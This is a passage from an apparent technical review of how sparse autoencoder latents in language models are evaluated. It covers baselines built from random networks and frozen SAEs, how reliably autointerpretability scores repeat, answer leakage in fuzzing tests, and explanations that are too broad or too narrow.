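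A latent that is active only on "record" has an entropy of 0. If its activation is spread evenly over four tokens, the entropy is log 4, or 2 bits. (The values that Heap and colleagues print for single latents are all below 1, so they seem to have rescaled it.)

The trained and random networks did differ in entropy. It rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but was generally lower in the random ones and did not show the same rise. One latent from layer 16 of a random network is active on the word "record", with an entropy of 0.001 and a fuzzing AUROC of 0.97. A latent from layer 20 of the trained network is active on parts of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie. Its entropy is higher, at 0.64, but its AUROC is lower, at 0.90, so ranking by score alone would put the single-word latent first.

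Entropy is more informative when combined with explanation scores than by itself, since the latents of the noise control had high entropy but no recognisable pattern. In the random versions, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have explanations that scored worse. The trained network showed this tendency more weakly, and it also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations. These latents are the best candidates for something the network learned.

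Heap and colleagues do not regard entropy as a direct measure of abstractness, and low entropy doesn't prove that a latent merely copies a token. For example, a latent that is active on "bank" only when the text is about rivers has an entropy of 0, although the network must use the context to tell the two senses of the word apart.

### Randomising the SAE instead

Korznikov and colleagues left the subject model alone and randomised part of the SAE. They built three baselines, which restrict either the decoder directions or the encoder templates that determine where each latent is active:

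- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The SAE can learn only when to use each one.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, but they may move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stays at 0.8 or more. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has strayed too far.
- The frozen encoder has random templates. The SAE can learn only each latent's threshold and the direction it adds.

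They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents and the same data in the same order. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o mini explain 200 latents from each SAE and then use each explanation to sort 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. The best baseline reached an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

Two further tests did not involve explanations. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best indicates a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how well it classifies texts. Causal editing replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French, and the score is the average of success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others. The headline results were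 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Those figures come from different baselines, as the full results for one type of SAE show:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

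Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They support this with a synthetic-data experiment in which good reconstruction coincided with poor recovery of the true features. The margins in the table are small for a comparison with partly random SAEs, but there are several reasons not to treat these baselines as equal to the trained SAE.

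First, the soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent. That is correct, but a latent can get partway there. Suppose its starting direction is **r** and the feature's direction **f** is perpendicular to it, as two random directions in 2,304 dimensions nearly are. The direction

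$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the features. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but even that limit allows a similarity of 0.31.

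Second, an autointerpretability score depends only on where a latent is active. In both decoder baselines, the encoder is free to learn where each latent is active, so their high scores do not show that arbitrary activation patterns look interpretable. The frozen encoder is the relevant null model, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. That share is still striking, since each template was a random direction.

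Third, the other two scores have high baselines. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for changing the fact and 1 for preserving the rest, for an average of 0.5. The fully trained SAE beat that baseline by 0.22 and the frozen decoder beat it by 0.05. In layer 19 of the same model, all the SAEs, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could not tell them apart. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 in layer 12 by using positions in the raw activations instead of latents. The soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder scored about the same.

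The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equal performance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and the results don't support a much stronger conclusion.

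### Tests that did find a difference

Bricken and colleagues found that trained single-layer models had clearly higher autointerpretability scores than random ones, according to Heap and colleagues. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, in which the gap was largest for small models.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison as part of SAEBench, using layer 10 of Pythia 1B before and after training. The SAEs for the trained model scored slightly higher on autointerpretability, which SAEBench measures by detection instead of fuzzing, and both sets of SAEs scored well above the raw activations. The difference between the trained and untrained models was much clearer on two tests with known concepts, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. The second test starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every professor is a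 man and every nurse is a woman. The researchers then remove the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession.

On a third test, the random network scored higher than the trained one. This test removes the latents for one class, such as dentists, and checks whether only the classifier for dentists gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because the random network's classifiers start with lower accuracy. The test was designed to compare SAEs on the same model.

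Chess gives the strongest contrast. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They suggest that concepts in language tend to be sparse, as a word like "serendipitous" is rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be. Another likely reason is that a chess model reading a list of moves has to compute where the pieces stand, since no single move contains the whole position. A random network hasn't been trained to do this, but it can pass on the word "record" without computing anything.

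The chess study also used known facts about the board rather than explanations written by a language model. These studies suggest that a test separates trained from random networks best when it tests for something the network must compute from its input. Average scores for short explanations seldom depend on such computation.

### Understandable without being learned

Heap and colleagues offer two accounts of why random networks yield interpretable latents. In one, the structure is already in the input. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of features, **x** = **Dz**, where **z** lists the strengths of the features and the columns of **D** are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix **W** gives

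$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

The same sparse strengths remain, with new directions. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, but a small random network with such functions preserved the pattern in a toy example. The other account is that random networks make their activations sparser whatever the input, and some of the toy experiments support this too. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

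In the SAEBench comparison, classifiers trained directly on the activations of the random Pythia 1B reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained model, so the random network preserves much of the information the classifiers need. An SAE applied to a random network can therefore find real regularities in text that the network has merely passed on. The first version of the paper by Heap and colleagues was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the title can be read literally. The latent for "record" is easy to understand, and a person who knew what it responds to could predict its activations.

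The results with random weights thus show that a high score does not imply a learned feature. If latents from trained and random networks are equally likely to score above 0.9, a score above 0.9 is no evidence that training produced the latent. A high score may still indicate that a latent is understandable. A random network is the wrong null model for that claim because its latents may well be understandable too. The noise control is a better null model, and its scores fell to chance, as they should.

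An understandable latent can still have a misleading explanation. One latent from a random network is active on the word "hand", and three of its five printed examples contain the phrase "on the other hand". Its explanation describes "references to physical body parts or objects held in the hand" and has an AUROC of 0.92, but the latent probably just responds to the token, regardless of meaning. Another explanation, about the token "ol", has an AUROC of 0.93, although the printed examples are words such as "undaunted" and "headhunted". These words have an obvious pattern in common, so the latent is understandable, but the explanation does not describe that pattern.

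None of this implies that the latents of trained networks are copies of the input, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this. Some latents plainly do more than copy the input. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responds to the bridge's English name, its translations and a photograph, and there is no reason to expect a random network to represent all of these by the same direction. Showing that a latent is learned requires evidence of this sort, which an average score over a dictionary does not provide.

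### Which baselines to use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the null model to fit the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether a result depends on training at all, while randomising a single block of layers tests whether it depends on what that block learned. Partly trained versions of a model, available for the Pythia family, can show when in training a result appears. Researchers can also shuffle the labels in a classification test, or rotate the activations at random. Rotation is useful for checking an existing SAE, whose latents should stop making sense, but less useful if one trains a new SAE afterwards, because the new SAE could learn the rotated directions.

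With several random versions, one can calculate how surprising the real result is. If *b* of *B* null models score at least as high as the real one, the *p*-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 null models reaches the real score, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The calculation takes little compute if each null model requires only another pass through the network. SAEs often require more, since a network with new weights needs a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one graphics card, so 20 null models of that size would take about ten days.

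They recommend, more modestly, that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three frozen baselines alongside it, use several random seeds where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately. SAEBench adds simpler comparisons with individual neurons, raw activations and principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). Existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B scored well above all three on autointerpretability. Such comparisons can show that an SAE describes the activations more understandably than the alternatives, but a claim about what the model has learned also needs a comparison with a random network. Another kind of baseline keeps the network and the SAE but replaces the scorer with a rule that ignores the explanation.

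## How much of a score comes from how the test was built?

Heap and colleagues found that scores often stayed much the same when they changed the network. Other researchers have changed the test instead. Whoever designs a test chooses a collection of text (a corpus), the passages to take from it, the model that writes the explanations and, for fuzzing, the tokens to mark. Paulo and Belrose argue for assessing latents without explanations partly because such choices influence the score. The choices can make a score unreliable, so that repeating the test gives a different result. They can also reveal the right answers, so that a high score is possible without an explanation.

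### Repeating the test

Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. They used SAEs for Pythia 160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and most experiments covered about 250 latents. They tried four corpora (the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia and computer code), two explainers, and three paraphrases of each explanation. They also ran the explainer on five random samples, each containing 10 of the 100 passages that activated the latent most.

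Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures lasting differences between latents, and the second measures how much a single latent's score varies when the test is repeated. If they are 0.01 and 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, so a quarter of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between latents. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when the data show no lasting differences.

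The table gives the ICC for each kind of change, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

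Changing only the wording of an explanation barely affected its simulation and detection scores but changed its fuzzing scores a lot. No score was reliable when a new sample was drawn.

A researcher who looks only at averages can easily miss this. In the following invented example, the average stays the same although the best latent becomes the worst:

| Latent | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
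| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 in all five draws, but the lists of the ten highest-scoring latents from two different draws shared just under one latent on average. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.4. When only the wording of the explanations changed, the lists shared about nine. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring latents for steering or for tracing a circuit may therefore be choosing largely by chance.

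Part of the problem is that the tests were short. Each detection test had only 20 passages, so changing one yes/no answer moved the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between latents was only 0.05 to 0.06, so one or two answers could decide a latent's rank. The low ICC shows that 20 passages are too few to rank these latents, but detection might well be reliable with more.

A new draw also produced a new explanation, but this does not account for most of the instability. For one Pythia latent, three of the five draws led to the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores were 0.73, 0.25 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 each time. The difference in simulation scores must come from the passages or from the scorer's answers to them, so researchers can't check reliability just by comparing the explanations,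 which would have been much less work.

The average simulation score also varied widely, from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws on Pythia. With more than 200 latents, random differences should nearly cancel in the average. The draws also came out in the same order on Apertus, with similar averages. Something in each draw therefore probably affected all latents alike. For example, the same random seed may have picked the same ranks from every latent's list of passages. Purity shows the same pattern, so some of the low ICC for both measures may be peculiar to this experiment. However, the rankings of latents were also unstable, and a shift common to all latents can't explain that.

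### Does a change of corpus count as noise?

A latent that scores well on the Pile and badly on Wikipedia may be specialised, in which case the change in score is informative. Van der Ben and colleagues raise this objection themselves. One of their Pythia latents got an explanation about bacterial species on the Pile and one about computer viruses on code, with similar simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79. The researchers suggest that the latent responds to a broader idea of infection. Each explanation may be right about the corpus it came from.

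They reply that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. They report that the ten best latents on each corpus overlapped 0.68 times as much as expected by chance. But 0.68 is also their average over all pairs of corpora for Pythia, so it is unclear whether the figure describes this pair in particular. The five random draws are better evidence because they all came from the same corpus, so specialisation can't explain why the scores changed.

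### Latents and dictionaries

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the choices they varied, taken together, account for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design does, for every kind of score and both models. Design mattered most for detection on Apertus, where they attribute 15% of the variation to it and 46% to the corpus. The paper gives these figures as 11% and 50% elsewhere. They describe the estimates as approximate because they did not test every combination of choices.

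Two SAEs tested in the same way may still be comparable, even if neither can be compared with an SAE from another paper. If repeating a test changes each latent's score by about 0.1 at random, the SAEBench average over 1,000 latents changes by only about 0.003. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a choice that raises or lowers every score, such as using an easier corpus. But Zhang and Wang expect the order of SAEs to be more robust than their absolute scores, because a different judge, prompt or set of questions would shift all the scores together.

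### Scoring without an explanation

Giving the same answer every time is the simplest rule that ignores the explanation, and Zhang and Wang point out that it can produce a perfect score. If a latent is active on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of test passages may contain no activating ones, so "inactive" is right every time. Likewise, "active" can be right every time for a latent that is active almost everywhere.

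Most tests avoid this extreme by including some activating passages, but the mix still determines what a constant answer can score. In the SAEBench test by Karvonen and colleagues, always answering "no" gets about 0.71. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes its test as following the SAEBench defaults, but lists two random windows instead of ten, plus two of the most strongly activating windows and ten sampled in proportion to activation. Always answering "yes" there would get 12/14, or about 0.86. A score of 0.80 is therefore higher than the best constant answer gets in the SAEBench test, but lower than it would get in the other.

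Fuzzing tests can give away the answers in a less obvious way. Xupeng Chen, in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, which cover 500 randomly chosen latents of an SAE for GPT-2. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a latent responds to weather, and one activating passage contains these words:

| Word | heavy | rain | fell | all | night |
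|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked | no | yes | no | no | no |

In an activating passage, the program that builds the test marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. The threshold here is 2.4, so only "rain" gets a mark. A non-activating passage has no activations, so the program marks tokens at random. It marks as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. The example has three active words but only one mark. If the other activating passages are similar, every non-activating passage will have three marks, such as "the", "met" and "on" in "the committee met again on Tuesday". A rule that answers "no" to any passage with three marks would then be right every time, without using any information about the weather.

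In the stored tests, activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and non-activating ones averaged 3.6. The counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which were given the explanations when they took the tests. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the program's code. The same code reproduced the stored order of the passages in every test, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is correct.

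The counting rule uses the exact number of marks in the non-activating passages, which a scorer doesn't know. Another rule uses only what is visible in the test, and answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage. It scored 0.905. Chen had found this rule after looking at the data, so he tested it unchanged on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. With only 27 tests for Gemma 2 2B, the rule's lead there was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

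The position of the marks can reveal the answer just as well. Neuronpedia had cut most of the GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth of 17 tokens. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The current version of delphi no longer centres the passages by default, but it always marks the token three quarters of the way through every non-activating passage. Only 4.3% of the activating passages have a mark there, so a rule based on that token reached 0.978 on test items that Chen built with a copy of delphi's method.

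There is a simple limit on what rules of this kind can achieve. If *p<sub>m</sub>* is the share of activating passages with a given pattern of marks *m*, and *q<sub>m</sub>* is the share of non-activating passages with that pattern, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}\sum_m |p_m-q_m|\right)$$

Suppose 90% of activating passages have one mark and 10% have three, while all non-activating passages have three. For a rule that only counts marks, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the limit is 0.95. If both kinds of passage have the same distribution of marks, the sum is zero and no such rule can score above 0.5.

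Simulation tests have similar weaknesses. On the centred GPT-2 passages, predicting activity on the middle token and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.73. Chen also trained a small model to predict activations in these passages. Without explanations, it scored 83% as high as it did with them.

In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, each file lists the five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity on every token of those five gives a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 could not have used this order because it did not see it. But the comparison shows that a scorer can get a large part of a simulation score by recognising the right passages, even if it cannot tell which tokens in them matter. Chen notes that a scorer deserves this credit if it recognises the passages from the explanation, but that picking out the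 tokens is a different achievement.

### Do scorers use these clues?

A rule can outperform the scorers even if they didn't use it. If they had counted marks reliably, they would have scored higher than 0.838. To test whether the scorers relied on the count at all, Chen looked at 613 activating passages that happened to have as many marks as the non-activating passages in the same test. A scorer that relied on the count should have rejected these more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted them slightly more often, by 5 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear difference.

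Gemini may have used the position of the marks to judge passages. It accepted activating passages 24 points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Such passages may be harder to judge for other reasons, but Llama accepted the same passages only about 4 points less often, a difference within the margin of error.

Chen then removed the clues by giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length. The counting and middle-token rules fell to about 0.50, as expected. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, which Chen ran locally, changed by 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer available, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead. It scored 0.028 higher without the clues, although a quarter of its responses were unreadable. These results show no sign that the marks had inflated the models' scores.

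Chen did not find that published rankings are wrong. Jev, the commercial classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch had compared with language models, scored 49 latents on both the stored passages and newly cut ones, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. This is weak reassurance, because the test for a harmful change in ranking may not be very sensitive. When Chen added an artificial position clue for half of the latents, the test detected no harm in 200 attempts, but the clue had hardly changed the ranking, so there was little to detect.

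Removing the marks also made little difference to a comparison between two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, changing the gap between their scores by 0.004. The larger dictionary had led by 0.03 in published scores, but the local copy of Llama scored the smaller one slightly higher even before the marks were removed.

### The shuffled explanation

Researchers can test whether a scorer uses the explanation by replacing it with the explanation of another latent. Paulo and colleagues had used shuffled explanations as a baseline for intervention scores. Chen applied the idea to simulation, using "natural windows", which are 64-token passages from web text, cut so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere. Both scorers, Jev and Llama 3.1 8B, clearly used the explanations. Jev's average correlation with the real activations was 0.331 when it had the right explanation and 0.013 when it had a shuffled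 one, and the right explanation did better for 46 of the 49 latents. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

Chen requires a score to beat every rule that ignores the explanation, and also requires that the score with a shuffled explanation not beat the best such rule. The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition. But that condition can be too strict for a scorer that ignores the marks, which may reach 0.84 entirely by reading the explanation and still fail because a rule it never used would have reached 0.97. Shuffling the explanation is a more direct check on what a particular scorer does. It is also easy to pass, since a vague or partly wrong explanation will usually do better than one about an unrelated subject. For example, "legal text" would beat a shuffled explanation for a latent that responds to all formal writing.

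### Better tests and better reporting

Matched marks repair fuzzing and require changing only the program that builds the test. For simulation, Chen recommends cutting passages at random offsets. On the natural windows, predicting activity on the middle token gave a correlation of only 0.003. The passages also need the special token that marks the beginning of a text. When Chen recomputed activations on the stored GPT-2 passages, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with this token and 0.08 without it.

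Papers would also report each score alongside that of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. For simulation, they would add the correlation after subtracting each passage's average from both the real and the predicted activations, which shows whether the scorer found the right tokens within a passage. They should also report window length. In a separate experiment with 43 latents, Jev scored 0.084 higher on 17-token windows than on 64-token ones, while centring the windows made almost no difference.

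These repairs don't make a score repeatable. Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking repeatability by running the test several times and varying one factor, by default the random draw. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between the highest-scoring latents should be at least twice the chance level. The second threshold is very low, since twice the chance level is less than one shared latent on average for the ten best of about 240. Detection on Pythia met it, with an overlap of 2.09 times chance, despite an ICC of 0.18. The check is practical for a sample of latents, as the five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

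They also propose a minimum reporting checklist:

| Item | What a paper should report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | its name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | how many activating examples, and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | the model's name and version |
| Stability | the ICC, the overlap between top latents, or both |

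SAEBench shows why such a checklist is needed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) supplies some details missing from SAEBench's published description. The explainer sees ten of the most strongly activating windows and five sampled in proportion to activation, each 21 tokens long. But the checklist leaves out the name of the scorer, which Van der Ben and colleagues kept fixed, as well as the number of non-activating passages and how the researchers chose and marked them. Without those details, a reader can't work out what score a scorer would get by always giving the same answer or by just counting the marks.

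## What can an explanation leave out and still score well?

Even if researchers repaired the tests and found a scorer that applied every explanation correctly, a high score would not guarantee a correct explanation, because the test passages may not reveal that it is too broad or too narrow. For a latent that is active on dogs, "animals" is too broad and "black poodles" is too narrow.

If we use the explanation to classify which inputs activate the latent, "animals" has perfect recall but low precision, because it fits every input that activates the latent and many that don't. "Black poodles" has perfect precision but low recall, because it fits only a small share of the inputs that activate the latent and no others.

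Many tests measure little besides recall. In a common test for image models, people see the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, since it leaves out images that fit the explanation without activating the neuron. Their example is a neuron that activates on pets, with six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1 because they fit all three activating images. Precision can't single out the right explanation either, because "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have a precision of 1. Intersection over union can, because it divides the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron by the number that do either or both. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal"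 and 0.33 for "cat".

Explanations written by language models are often too broad. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, OpenAI researchers criticised the original scoring method in 2024 for depending too much on recall, which let broad explanations score well even when they were inaccurate. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a latent whose strongest activations are consistently on the word "forever", but whose label on Neuronpedia is "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The label fits every strong example, but it also covers words such as "permanent", and the examples give no evidence that the latent is active on those.

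*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how a label can end up too broad. If a latent is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the explainer will probably leave out the condition. The paper also checked explanations against regular expressions (formal search patterns) that supplied the right answer. About half of the explanations were practically perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. This error matters more when the label names an ability. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that many supposed reasoning latents respond to words that often accompany reasoning rather than to reasoning itself.

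Adding random non-activating passages to a test can fail to reveal that an explanation is too broad. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of a million passages, and its explanation fits those 100 and another 100 as well, so its precision is 0.5. A test with 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones will include a passage the explanation wrongly fits only about 1% of the time. In the other 99%, the explanation gets a perfect score from a flawless scorer, even though it is wrong about half of the passages it fits.

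### Statistics that penalise the wrong breadth

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 statistics give lower scores to explanations that are too narrow or too broad. They started from the list of inputs that fit a correct explanation. The missing labels test removes half of the list at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the list with random inputs, which imitates one that is too broad. A statistic passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. They required this both for real neurons in image and language models and for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

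| Result | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Fail when the explanation is too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Fail when it is too narrow | Precision, mean activation difference, and both balanced accuracy and AUROC with the neuron as the classifier |
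| Fail both | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |

(F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The mean activation difference compares the average activation on inputs that fit the explanation with the average on those that don't.)

Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. In the example with a million passages, the broad explanation is right about all the active passages and about 99.99% of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99995, but its F1 falls to 0.67. For simulated neurons that are active on more than 10% of inputs, every statistic except recall penalises the broad explanation. SAE latents, however, are designed to be active rarely, so balanced accuracy barely penalises a broad explanation of a latent.

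The Pearson correlation passes only on a random sample. In the extra labels test, the score fell for 99.9% of real neurons on random samples, but for only 60% on the mix of top and random passages that became standard for simulation.

The added inputs are random, whereas a real label is usually too broad in a systematic way, like "animals" for dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results with real superclasses. They also compared the statistics on neurons whose correct explanation is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They measured how reliably each statistic ranked correct neuron-explanation pairs above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation scored 0.88, recall 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66.

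Using a better statistic on a random sample requires a language model to judge many passages. For a latent that is active on 0.01% of passages, the model would have to judge about a million to cover 100 activating ones. It can judge far fewer if the non-activating passages are chosen to resemble the activating ones, because a broad explanation is most likely to fail on passages like these.

### The interpretability illusion

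An explanation can also be too narrow because all the examples came from one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran into this before language models wrote explanations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they studied an early language model by reading the ten sentences on which a neuron in its last layer was most active. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia-based dataset began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who read only one of these sets would have found a clear explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

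Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences of 80% of the 25 neurons they examined, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other, even if the direction has nothing to do with what they share. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in another collection tend to share something different. They therefore recommend checking every interpretation on several collections.

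SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion because they are inactive on most text, so they have fewer weak activations that the strongest examples could leave out. But the strongest examples can still mislead. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) lists a latent of Llama 3.1 8B whose label is about climate change and its impacts, but which is active on nearly 97% of all tokens.

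### Writing new texts from the explanation

If a corpus lacks the cases needed to test an explanation, researchers can have a language model write texts from the explanation, as SAGE does, and measure the latent's activations on them instead of relying on a scorer's judgment. For the "forever" latent, they could test whether "lasting, enduring, eternal states" is too broad by checking whether the latent activates on a text about a permanent job.

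Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, developed a test of this kind for image models. An image generator makes pictures from the explanation, and the test compares the neuron's activations on these pictures and on ordinary photographs. If the explanation is right, the neuron should be more active on the generated pictures. They checked the method on output neurons with known classes. For one image classifier, the correct class names had an average AUROC of 0.98 and random ones 0.47. The classifiers also responded similarly to generated and natural images of the same class, so the pictures' artificial look did not seem to matter much. *LINE* (2026), a newer method for explaining neurons in image models, uses *CoSy* as a benchmark.

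For language models, *FADE* calls the corresponding measure clarity. Clarity is AUROC rescaled so that 0 means no separation between generated texts and random natural texts, and 1 means perfect separation. One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Texts written from that label do not activate the latent reliably, so clarity is low. Yet the label scores well on purity and responsiveness. Responsiveness measures whether the latent activates more on natural passages that a language model rates as fitting the label than on other natural passages.

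Labels often come close to the right concept but are too imprecise to produce activating texts. *FADE* found a cluster of SAE latents with such labels. Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 for clarity in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.29 in one of about 65,000, but responsiveness hardly changed (0.67 and 0.64). In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity.

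Tests based on generated inputs mainly measure precision, so an explanation that is too narrow can still score well. If a latent is active on all formal writing and its explanation is "legal text", every legal text will activate it and the explanation will get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this bias to the comparison inputs. The test assumes that none of these fit the explanation, but some may, as when the comparison photographs for "dog" include dogs. Researchers therefore use statistics that work even when some fitting inputs are not labelled as fitting, but these statistics also fail to penalise explanations that are too narrow. Both statistics in *CoSy* fail the missing labels test, which checks for this problem.

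As a remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on natural ones, and combining the two. DAFI, the agent described earlier, instead writes prompts that fall just outside the explanation. A formal business letter, for example, would activate the latent and show that "legal text" is too narrow.

### Using the activations as a reward

*SAEExplainer* uses generated texts to train the explainer. The explainer proposes several explanations for a latent, and another language model writes texts for each. An explanation's score is the latent's highest activation on those texts. This method trains the explainer to prefer the highest-scoring explanation to one that sounds plausible but scores lower.

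For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default label was about coding syntax and web development, and a text based on it did not activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* described the latent as responding to references to the programming language Dart, and named one of Dart's libraries and several other terms. A text with those terms reached an activation of 135.5, above the previously recorded maximum of 80.6. But one such text is enough for a high reward, so the reward does not show whether all the listed terms matter or whether the latent also responds to something other than Dart.

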